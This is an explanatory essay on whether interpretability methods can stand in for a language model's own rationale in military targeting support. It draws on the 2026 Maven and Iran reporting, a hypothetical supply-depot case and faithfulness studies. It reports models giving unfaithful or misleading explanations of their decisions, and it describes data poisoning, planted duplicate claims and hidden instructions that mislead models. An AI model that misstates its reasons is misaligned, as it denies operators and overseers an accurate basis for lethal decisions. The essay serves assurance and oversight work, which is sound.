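# Could interpretability tools replace a model's own rationale in military decision support?

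## Military decision support and the need for grounds

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers recommendations to a person who decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems to the 1970s, when developers relied on complex decision trees and gradually added more expert knowledge to them. Machine learning has since moved the effort from writing rules to training on data. The purpose has changed less than the methods, and these systems still help a staff understand what is happening, by turning raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and choose what to do, by generating and ranking courses of action.

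Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are a recent addition to military decision support. Other programs detect vehicles in satellite images or pick signals out of radar data. The language model handles text. It summarizes reports, ranks or classifies what they describe, and makes a recommendation, such as how to classify a building. The operator, who receives the recommendation, then acts on it, rejects it or passes it on. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a fuller, imagined system that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sourcing and an estimate of collateral damage, and produces new strike options when a target prepares to move.

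The model can also give reasons in its own words, which are called its self-generated rationale. Researchers call this text a chain of thought when the model writes it before the answer, and a post-hoc rationale when the model writes it afterwards. Vendors sell this ability as a feature. Wood and colleagues report that Palantir, the American data-analysis company, claims users of its MetaConstellation platform can ask questions in plain English to clarify the system's outputs. An operator who asks why a system recommends something therefore gets the explanation from the same software whose recommendation is in doubt.

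### Maven and the 2026 Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform for targeting and command. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes it as software that combines more than 150 data inputs to inform commanders' decisions. Reporters have written a good deal about the role of Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, in the system, but officials have said much less on the record.

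US officials have confirmed that the military used AI in its Iran operations. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, acknowledged using a range of AI tools and counted 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video covered that March by DefenseScoop, a defence-technology news site, that the tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He named no system. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, came closest to officially confirming the use of Claude. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that it would take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic products then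 in use in Iran operations. Stanley later stated under oath that Maven had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours and that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was already in use within the Maven programme, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. He credited the figure to Maven as a whole, so Grok's share of it is unclear. In October 2026 the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", acknowledging that it had been using them.

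Most accounts of what Claude did inside Maven come from anonymous sources. Several told the BBC that the model was built into the platform, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said on the record that it was deeply integrated there. The accounts differ on its tasks. The source for CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* said Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports while people directed the targeting. Sources in Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, said the model flagged potential targets for commanders. The BBC's sources described both target identification and one-page briefs for senior officers. These accounts may describe the same activity, since deciding which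 sites to include in a summary is already part of choosing targets. But the on-record statements do not establish how close the model came to target selection.

The pace is better documented, and it limits what an operator can do with any explanation. An American corps had earlier shown that 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003, according to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the campaign's first month at 13,000 targets, or about one every three minutes around the clock. Many teams shared that load, but former officials told him that the systems had largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

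In one strike in the first hours, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Unnamed officials close to the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the database still classed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown new walls and entrances for years. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to the officials, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence puts its software at fault. By late September 2026 the Pentagon had not released its findings, and CBS News could not verify whether Claude played any part in the strike, so Minab is not evidence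 about language models or their explanations. It is relevant here because, if the officials are right, some staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

### What the rules leave open

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas notes that it leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. The directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, nominates targets or ranks courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways regard this as a critical gap. They say that such software has already framed the choice by the time the human sees it, and that policymakers have paid it little attention because they presume that a system which only advises leaves human judgment intact.

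Despite this gap, the law of armed conflict still makes commanders responsible for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software". Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output built on it. To answer, a commander needs grounds, meaning something that justifies relying on a particular recommendation or refusing it. The law requires grounds but does not specify their form, and the directive that might have done so does not cover this software.

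The model's own rationale is the obvious candidate for the grounds of a recommendation, because it is easy to produce, quick to read and already in the operator's language. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve models' reasoning traces and to consider buying only systems whose traces are faithful. CSET, in a separate report on decision support, warns that language models can present wrong information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. If both are right, a stored trace is useful only to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the recommendation.

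### A building and five reports

In a hypothetical case, a language model reads five reports about one building and recommends classifying it as a supply depot.

| Report | Content | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A | Analyst's note on last week's drone footage: trucks at the loading bay on four nights | None known |
| B | Site record that lists the building as an army warehouse | Three years old; the army has since given up the lease |
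| C | Summary of an intercepted call about a delivery to the same street | Does not identify the building |
| D | Allied service's report that the army stores fuel there | Copies one informant's claim |
| E | Headquarters digest that the army stores fuel there | Copies the same informant's claim |

In its rationale, the model concludes with high confidence that the building is a depot because five reports agree and the truck traffic points to regular military deliveries, which would make it a depot. The rationale reads well, but the five reports come from only four sources, one of them out of date, and nothing in it would lead a hurried reader to find that out. The building may or may not be a depot, since report A could describe either a lawful target or a bakery's storeroom.

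That short text has three functions. First, it lists the reports on which the recommendation supposedly depends. An operator who learned that the classification would not hold without B would open B and check its date. Second, it states the criterion applied, here regular military deliveries. The operator can dispute that criterion, for instance by pointing out that wholesalers also receive trucks at night, but if the model had in fact responded to the word "warehouse" in B, the operator would be disputing the wrong thing. Third, it signals doubt or fails to. An operator who sees "High" takes it as a signal to move on to the next item, and at Minab some staff apparently drew the same conclusion when there was no message at all. CSET adds that better software will not remove all doubt, because some questions, such as what an enemy will do, are inherently uncertain.

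A rationale can do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, its list of reports might be accurate while its stated confidence is baseless. A tool that replaces the list might therefore leave the criterion and the stated confidence unchanged.

Operators and assurance staff also need different things from a rationale. An operator is judging one building, perhaps in a few minutes, usually cannot see inside the model, and wants to know whether to act on this recommendation now. Assurance staff test, approve, monitor and investigate the system rather than use it in operations. They can run it on thousands of cases for which they already have the answers, and plant a stale record to see whether the stated confidence drops. Suppose a checking tool wrongly flagged one sound recommendation in ten. Assurance staff could measure that error rate and allow for it. Operators working through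 430 sound targets a day would face 43 false alarms, and would probably learn to ignore the tool. Assurance staff share the operator's interest in a single case only after an incident, when they need a record of what the system computed at the time.

### Inside the model, and what a faithful explanation is

A language model processes a report only mechanically. Software splits the text into short pieces, usually words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. A series of layers, often several dozen, then updates each list using the lists for earlier text. In later layers, the numbers for "depot" can therefore include information from a sentence in report B. After the last layer, the network converts the list for the last piece of text into probabilities for the next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

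Activations are the numbers a model's layers compute as they process an input. The weights, by contrast, are set during training and stay the same for every input. When the model outputs "supply depot", the activations for that input produced those words, and anyone with sufficient access can record them.

A model writes a post-hoc rationale the same way it writes its answer, one piece of text after another. The network can still draw on activations from the earlier text, so the rationale can accurately explain the answer, but nothing guarantees that it will. Training ordinarily rewards text that resembles what people write or that raters prefer, and it does not compare the stated reasons with the computation behind the answer. A chain of thought is more closely linked to the answer because the written steps go back into the network as input and can shape what follows, but the answer need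 not follow from them.

Researchers therefore distinguish plausible explanations, which sound right to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect what actually produced the answer. The depot rationale is plausible, but if the model would have given the same classification on report B alone, the part about five agreeing reports is not faithful. "The word 'warehouse' in report B settled it" might be faithful and still strike an officer as too silly to believe. A reader can judge plausibility from the text, but researchers have to measure faithfulness by experiment. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer, and it is most useful then because it exposes the bad reason.

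### The independence question

Checking a rationale against something else helps only if the same failure would not make both wrong. Reports D and E share an informant, so a single lie or mistake by that informant makes both wrong, even though they look like two confirmations. Any check on a model's account can be tested the same way, by asking what single failure would make both the account and the check wrong.

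Asking the same model to justify itself again is a poor check, because whatever led it to misdescribe its reasons the first time can do so again. Deliberate tampering makes the problem worse. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts a model's training data so that it learns subtly wrong behaviour. The same poisoning could produce both a wrong classification and a plausible defence of it. A second model from another vendor would probably avoid that failure, but it would still take in the same five reports, count D and E as two, and trust B.

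The same question applies to safeguards already in use. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that after Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already caught some anomalies. How independent these checks are depends on the data they use. A re-review limited to the main targeting database would have missed the analyst's 2019 remarks and been misled by the same gap in the data.

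Tools that analyze a model's activations do not rely on its stated reasons, so a fluent but false rationale need not distort their results. In the depot case, such a tool might show that B drove the classification even though the rationale gives all five reports equal credit. That finding would still describe the model rather than the building. If the only sign that B is out of date is in a lease office's files, inspecting the network will not reveal it, and someone has to check B against sources outside the model.

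## What a model's own rationale can and cannot show

An interpretability tool that replaces a model's own rationale for a particular job has to do that job better, so the comparison depends on how often rationales mislead. Early experiments showed that they can. A larger study from 2026 found them useful on average, but an operator judges one building at a time, and the average is little help in deciding whether to trust the rationale for that building.

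### Reasons written after the answer, and before it

A rationale written after the answer only has to be consistent with that answer. A model that answers "supply depot" can cite five agreeing reports and regular truck traffic even if it responded only to the word "warehouse" in report B, so the operator cannot tell from the rationale whether the other four reports mattered.

People can also give convincing reasons for a choice without reporting its cause. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites psychological work in which researchers covertly manipulated the outcomes of people's choices, and the people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had never made.

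A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and the reasoning can shape the answer but doesn't have to. The model has all five reports as input while it writes its steps, so the word "warehouse" can influence the classification directly without appearing in the reasoning. The model may also have nearly settled on the answer before it writes the first step. Wang points to recent evidence that reasoning models sometimes settle on an answer before they produce much of the reasoning that seems to lead to it. Even a correct worked solution is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, since a model can describe one way of adding two numbers while its layers use another.

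### The hint experiments

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers often planted hints to test whether a model's rationale leaves out what influenced its answer (Turpin et al., 2023; Chen et al., 2025). In these tests, the experimenter runs the model on a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that suggests one of the answers. If the answer switches, the hint caused the switch. The experimenter then checks whether the explanation mentions the hint. Sometimes the explanation leaves it out and contains only plausible reasons for the answer that the hint produced.

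The same test would work on the depot. Assurance staff could add a line stating that the brigade commander already believes the building is a depot, then check whether the classification changes and whether the rationale mentions the commander. If the classification changes but the rationale doesn't mention the commander, it omits an influence that an operator would want to know about.

The hint experiments established that models sometimes give unfaithful explanations, but they are much less useful for estimating how often this happens in ordinary work, because each test involves one known cue and one expected effect. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer models increasingly resist such cues. When a model ignores the hint, the test cannot assess its explanations, which may be no better than before. Results from hint tests also may not carry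 over to other questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 points on general benchmark questions.

### Testing an explanation by what it predicts

Mayne and colleagues instead start from the idea that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This property is called simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare rationales with input attributions and distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the observer has already seen the model's answer and must predict its answer after the input changes. The counterfactual version is the harder test for a rationale, since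 a rationale that mentions "military deliveries" reveals the original answer but not the answer to the changed input.

The depot case shows how a change to the input can separate two accounts of the same classification.

| Change to the input | Forecast from the rationale | Result if "warehouse" in report B settled the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove report B | Still a depot, since four reports remain | The classification changes |
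| Remove the truck sightings from report A | Doubtful, perhaps no longer a depot | Still a depot |
| Remove reports D and E | Probably still a depot, with less confidence | Still a depot |

An observer who trusted the rationale would get the first row wrong and possibly the second. The third row hardly distinguishes between the accounts, so the staff would learn little from a test made up of such changes.

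To turn this into a score, Mayne and colleagues compare the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. The difference alone is misleading, because an observer who already predicts well has little room to improve. They therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

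Suppose assurance staff prepare 100 altered versions of cases like the depot one. An observer correctly predicts 70 of the model's answers without the rationales and 79 with them. The rationales removed a net 9 of the observer's 30 errors, so the score is 9 ÷ 30 = 0.30. A score of 1 would mean that the observer predicted every answer correctly with the rationales, and 0 that they made no difference to accuracy. A negative score would mean that the observer did better without them.

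The division makes the score unstable when the baseline is already high. An observer whose accuracy rises from 0.98 to 0.99 scores 0.50, although only one prediction in a hundred changed. Anyone quoting a gain should also quote the two accuracies.

### What Mayne and colleagues found

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of related questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Except for the dilemmas, each question briefly described a row of a table, such as a patient's age, chest pain and test results, and offered a choice between two answers. The second question in a pair usually described another row of the same table that differed in at most two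 features. This avoided the impossible cases that edits in earlier tests could produce, such as a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40.

Five language models served as the observer. Most were fairly small, and four were also among the 18. Each predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, once with and once without the explanation that the tested model had written for the first. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

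| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |

Explanations helped observers with every model, with gains between 11 and 37%. The largest gain removed about a third of the observers' errors. Larger models did better up to a modest size, beyond which size didn't matter much. More reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but didn't help GPT-5.2.

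The last column gives the rate of what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading explanations, those after which all five observers wrongly predicted the model's behaviour. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 6 to 9% for the commercial ones. It does not measure how often the models' original answers were wrong.

In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the number of deaths was equal and that keeping to the current path is generally better than steering into pedestrians. A reader would expect the same choice whoever was in the car. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, contradicting the rule it had given. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar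 explanation and reversed its choice in the same way.

The models answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance. To measure the effect of chance, Mayne and colleagues ran two of the open models repeatedly. Random variation would have limited even a perfect predictor of Gemma 3 27B to a gain of about 91%, and of Qwen 3 32B to about 78%. Both models scored about 35%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

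Misleading explanations also occur outside moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and explained this mainly by her occupation, without mentioning race or marital status. When the researchers changed the description to a divorced Black woman with the same job, the prediction reversed. The depot case raises the same concern, because the rationale credits all five reports but never mentions the word that might have decided the outcome. Across the income dataset, though, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex and age did not. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as difficulty in putting the most relevant factors into words, not as an attempt to hide bias.

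### How far the result reaches

The gain depends heavily on the subject. Averaged over the models, it ranged from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. It was negative for some small models on the dilemmas, including −30% for Gemma 3 12B, so observers would have done better without that model's explanations. Mayne and colleagues also tested two models on short written scenarios about social stereotypes. The gain was 9% for Qwen 3 32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main test. The subject may explain the drop, since the moral dilemmas scored low too. But the format may also matter, because these were the only questions from outside the main datasets. Five intelligence reports that partly copy one another are even less like a table row than these scenarios are.

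The observers in that study were language models, and the more capable ones benefited less from the explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 5 percentage points, against 11 or 12 for the three weaker observers. The explanations helped partly by reducing how often observers wrongly expected the model to change its answer, from 17 to 39% of the cases where it did not to between 12 and 20%. A rationale that persuades an operator that the classification is stable is therefore helpful in most cases but harmful in the depot case, where removing one old record might overturn the classification.

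Evidence on human readers is thinner. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people GPT-4's answers to yes/no general-knowledge questions, described as a "robot's", and asked them to predict its answers to reworded questions. People predicted better when they could also read GPT-4's explanation. Using language models as judges, Hong and Roth also compared reasoning written before the answer with reasons written afterwards. Reasoning written before the answer raised a weaker judge's accuracy by 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by 15, while reasons written afterwards raised it by 32 and 16. For this purpose, then, asking the model to think first had no advantage. None of the participants was a targeting officer working through a queue of cases, and GPT-4 is an old model, so the study is better evidence that explanations help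 people predict a model's answers than of how much they help.

Karvonen and colleagues give a reason to expect worse results outside such tidy tasks. They searched several models' responses to real user requests for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of computer code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing the arithmetic, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had led the model to the wrong range. The word "warehouse" could skew a classification in the same way. The researchers also searched the responses of reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause is hard to predict even after reading the chain of thought.

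### Plausible reasons and the source of a decision

Wang argues that an account of a decision can help predict it without identifying why it was made. The claim that a system predicts decisions requires only that its predictions come true, and the claim that it produces good rationales requires only that readers find them sensible. The claim that it explains a decision requires evidence that the account reflects what produced the decision. Wang's argument concerns language models that explain human decisions, such as why a person refused a gamble. Applying it to a model's account of its own decision is an extension, but it carries over well because the logic does not depend on who made the decision.

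Testing whether a rationale is plausible and helps readers predict decisions is not enough, because a narrator that learns only the outcome could pass both tests. It could write a persuasive reason for the outcome, and that reason might even improve readers' predictions, since sensible reasons often fit sensible decisions. If this narrator scores as well as the system under test, the score cannot show that the system has any access to the source of the decision.

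In a similar comparison, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, then measured the gain again. The outside model had no access to the tested model's computation, but its explanations still produced most of the gain. For the GPT-5 models, outside explanations gave a gain of 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own. Across the five families, a model's own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger.

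The advantage is consistent, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision criteria. It also held for the Gemma models, which produce no separate reasoning that the explanation could copy. But explanations from another model, given only the question and the answer, provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Models trained on similar text may well use similar criteria, so another model's reasons could be correct just because the two models are alike. An operator who finds the depot rationale helpful is probably getting mostly a competent account of why a similar system might classify a similar building as a depot.

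Wang recommends specifying what an explanation is supposed to track, then running a test that only a correct explanation would pass. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried one such test on small open models. Each model chose between short profiles, for example of films, and named a fact that a rejected profile lacked, such as the date of a director's death. Rastogi inserted a sentence supplying that fact, asked again, and compared the effect with that of an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the depot case, the model might say it ruled out a bakery's storeroom because no report mentions civilian deliveries. The tester would add such a report and see whether the classification changes, then do the same with a report about the weather.

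In one of three designs, the missing fact changed the model's choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often. The difference was not statistically significant in the other two designs. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when Rastogi put it in the profile the model had named than in one it had not mentioned. So the stated reason was a more reliable guide to which part of the input the choice was sensitive to than to what mattered there. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact the model had called missing. One independent researcher ran the study on models of modest size, and the rate could be quite different for a commercial model.

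Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that different measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially about the same explanations. A vendor that reports one favourable score has therefore shown only that its rationales pass one test, which does not settle whether they are faithful.

### What the five reports would need

An operator with the depot rationale is better placed than one with only the label, if the average results hold for such cases at all. The rationale points the operator to the trucks and the reports, and it offers a criterion that the operator can dispute. It cannot establish that B was only one of five items that counted toward the answer. The text would read the same if B alone had determined the answer, and the operator has no sign that this rationale belongs to the misleading minority. If B's role matters, the operator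 has to open B, or someone with access to the system has to remove it and run the model again.

Assurance staff can build hundreds of altered depot cases and calculate the gain for their own model on their own kind of report, which would be far more informative than a figure from medical tables. They should include an outside model's explanations in the comparison, because a tool or rationale that does no better than those adds no information about this particular system. They should also separately count the cases that mislead every observer, since a good average can hide them. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models with no evident reason to misreport, so their figures are weak evidence about a model that an adversary has poisoned.

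Stored chains of thought, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep, are not clearly better than the short explanation. For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation written for the user predicted behaviour better than the raw reasoning, which was more than five times as long. The raw reasoning can also become less useful from one model to the next. OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought a core goal, but it reported in September 2026 that this ability had decreased substantially in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage that Gizmodo quoted.

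The weakest part of the rationale is probably the "high confidence" at the end. Mayne and colleagues asked their models to label each answer as high, medium or low confidence. Answers labeled high were right 57% of the time, those labeled medium 58%, and the few labeled low 68%. High confidence did go with more informative explanations, particularly in the commercial models, but the label was almost no guide to whether the answer was correct. These were difficult questions on which most models did only somewhat better than chance, and a military system might be better calibrated. Until its testers have shown that it is, an operator should not treat "high" as a reason to leave report B unopened.

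## Input attribution: tracing an answer to the reports behind it

An operator with time to open only one of five reports needs to know which one the answer depends on. Input attribution scores how much each part of the input, whether a whole report, a sentence or a single word, influenced the answer, without relying on the model's stated reasons. Perturbation methods remove or alter parts of the input and measure how the answer changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the answer is to each part without altering the input.

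Google's AI Overviews, which answers searches with text from a language model, once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, because it had picked up a joke from Reddit. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) use the incident to show how attribution can find the comment responsible for an answer. They write that it can also trace wrong answers to outdated documents. Report B, the three-year-old site record, is such a document.

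### Removing one report at a time

Leave-one-out is the simplest perturbation method. The tester runs the model on all five reports and notes the probability it assigns to "supply depot", then deletes one report and runs it again:

score of a report = probability with all reports − probability without that report

Testing n reports takes n + 1 runs, so five reports take six. The tester needs to change the input and read the probability of the answer, but doesn't need the model's weights. Some vendors don't provide that probability. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of a comparison because their interfaces don't give customers probabilities. A customer could still run each version of the input many times and count how often the answer changes, but would pay for every repetition.

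The method suits classification, where the answer is a short label. It is harder to apply to a paragraph recommending a course of action, because the same advice in different words would register as a change. If the model's chain of thought quotes report B, deleting B but keeping the chain of thought leaves B's influence in place. Having the model write a new chain of thought for every run avoids this but takes much longer.

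### Two reports that repeat one claim

Suppose the model relies on the informant's fuel claim in reports D and E, not on the word "warehouse" in B. The other three reports stay in the input throughout.

| Fuel reports in the input | Probability of "supply depot" |
|---|---|
| D and E | 0.86 |
| D only | 0.85 |
| E only | 0.84 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Leave-one-out gives D a score of 0.86 − 0.84 = 0.02 and E a score of 0.86 − 0.85 = 0.01. An operator would conclude that neither report matters, yet removing both makes the classification collapse. When the tester removes only one, the other still supports the classification. An adversary could exploit this by planting the same false claim in two channels, so that each copy looks harmless.

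Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid the problem by averaging. The tester imagines adding the reports one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the probability rises when each one arrives. With two reports there are two orders:

- D raises the probability by 0.55 if it comes first (0.85 − 0.30) and by 0.02 if it comes second (0.86 − 0.84), an average of 0.285.
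- E raises it by 0.54 if it comes first and by 0.01 if it comes second, an average of 0.275.

The two values add up to 0.56, which is exactly the gap between having both reports and having neither.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested input attribution on decision models, which return probabilities over fixed options and write no text, so there was no rationale for attribution to replace. Delaunay planted arbitrary rules in the instructions, for example that a routine medical note counts as an emergency if it contains a certain code word. When one word triggered the rule, leave-one-out and Shapley values both found it every time. When either of two words was enough, only 71% of the words that leave-one-out ranked highest were real triggers, and with three such words the figure fell to 64%. For Shapley values, it was 100% in both cases.

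Leave-one-out can do better than Shapley values. On invented emergency-room notes, where one or two sentences decided the case, about 55% of leave-one-out's top words fell in those sentences, against 48% for Shapley values and 33% for a random ranking. These figures are for the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Leave-one-out has trouble when evidence overlaps, as it often does in intelligence reports. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for documents that software retrieves to answer a question, where leave-one-out is faster but less robust when supporting sentences repeat one another.

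Shapley values don't distinguish reports that duplicate each other from reports that support a conclusion only in combination. Wang and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a model that concludes Alice is taller than Charlie from two sentences, one comparing Alice with Bob and the other Bob with Charlie. Suppose the depot classification had needed both D and E in this way, so that either alone left the probability at 0.30. Each would get a Shapley value of 0.28, almost the same as in the original example. But removing either report would now overturn the classification, whereas removing one in the original example changed almost nothing.

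The four probabilities in the table are enough to tell the two cases apart. The tester calculates an interaction score:

both − D only − E only + neither = 0.86 − 0.85 − 0.84 + 0.30 = −0.53

A negative score means the reports duplicate each other. If the model had needed both, the score would have been +0.56. In Delaunay's tests with two interchangeable trigger words, this kind of calculation identified the words and the rule in 82% of cases, and in every case after he converted the probabilities to log-odds, a scale that spreads out values close to 0 and 1.

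A score of −0.53 would give an analyst a reason to compare reports D and E, and the analyst might then notice that they share an informant. The score alone doesn't prove this, because reports from two informants who had independently seen fuel in the building could produce the same four probabilities. In that case, the agreement should raise the analyst's confidence.

### Gradients, and what each method costs

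A model turns its input text into numbers, and a gradient method calculates how fast the answer's probability would change if each number changed slightly. Software can compute all these rates in a single backward pass through the network, so the amount of computation hardly depends on how many reports there are. However, the method requires the model's weights, which an outside customer of a commercial model does not have.

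A rate measured at one point can mislead in the same way as leave-one-out. With D and E both present, the probability is already near its ceiling, and a slight change to either report barely moves it. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by starting from a baseline, such as blank text, and moving towards the real input in small steps, measuring the rates at each step:

score of an input number = (its real value − its baseline value) × its average rate along the path

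The scores add up to the difference between the answer's probability on the real input and on the baseline. Each step between the two inputs takes a forward and a backward pass, and testers commonly use a few dozen steps or more. The intermediate inputs aren't text, since no word lies halfway between "warehouse" and a blank, so the model is processing inputs of a kind that wasn't in its training data.

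The table compares the computation needed for the depot case and for a finer analysis of 60 sentences. The sampled version follows a rule of thumb from *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which caps runs at ten per document.

| Method | Runs for 5 reports | Runs for 60 sentences | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 61 | Answer probabilities |
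| Exact Shapley values | 32 | About 10¹⁸ | Answer probabilities |
| Sampled Shapley values | 32 | 600 | Answer probabilities |
| Integrated gradients | Dozens of double passes | Dozens of double passes | Weights |

How long this takes depends mostly on how much text the model writes. Delaunay timed 512 runs, enough for a sampled Shapley estimate, on a single graphics card. The runs took 1 to 3 seconds on the faster decision models and about 15 seconds on an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters that returned one piece of text. When that model wrote a structured answer or a chain of thought, the same analysis took between 4 and 41 minutes. At that rate, the 32 runs for the depot would take between 15 seconds and two and a half minutes. That might fit within the few minutes an operator has, though a much larger model would be slower on the same hardware.

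For longer inputs, Wang and colleagues' tool shortens the search. It divides the input into groups, scores each group, discards the lowest-scoring half, splits the rest and repeats until single passages remain. In one test, the tool found 89% of the false passages that an attacker had planted in the documents a model used to answer questions. Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model to cite its own sources. This took less computation, but an instruction hidden in a document could make the model cite the wrong passage. Rerunning the model without the passage avoids relying on the model's own account of its sources.

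### Whether the scores point to the right text

When text is deleted, the model may react to the gap and not to the loss of information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticizes both gradient and deletion methods on related grounds. Gradients measure the response to tiny changes, when a person wants to know about a change of realistic size, and deletion produces inputs unlike those in training. The second objection is probably weaker for whole reports than for words, because a list of four reports is still normal input, while a sentence without its verb is not. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, note that it is unclear what should replace the removed text.

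In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much that choice matters. For seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, they scored words by gradients and by attention weights, which measure how heavily the network draws on each earlier piece of text. They then kept the top-scoring fifth of the words, deleted or replaced the rest, and checked whether the kept words preserved the model's answer better than 50 random sets of the same size. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the top-scoring words did worse than random ones. Most of these failures involved gradients, which tended to give high scores to small words at the start of a sentence.

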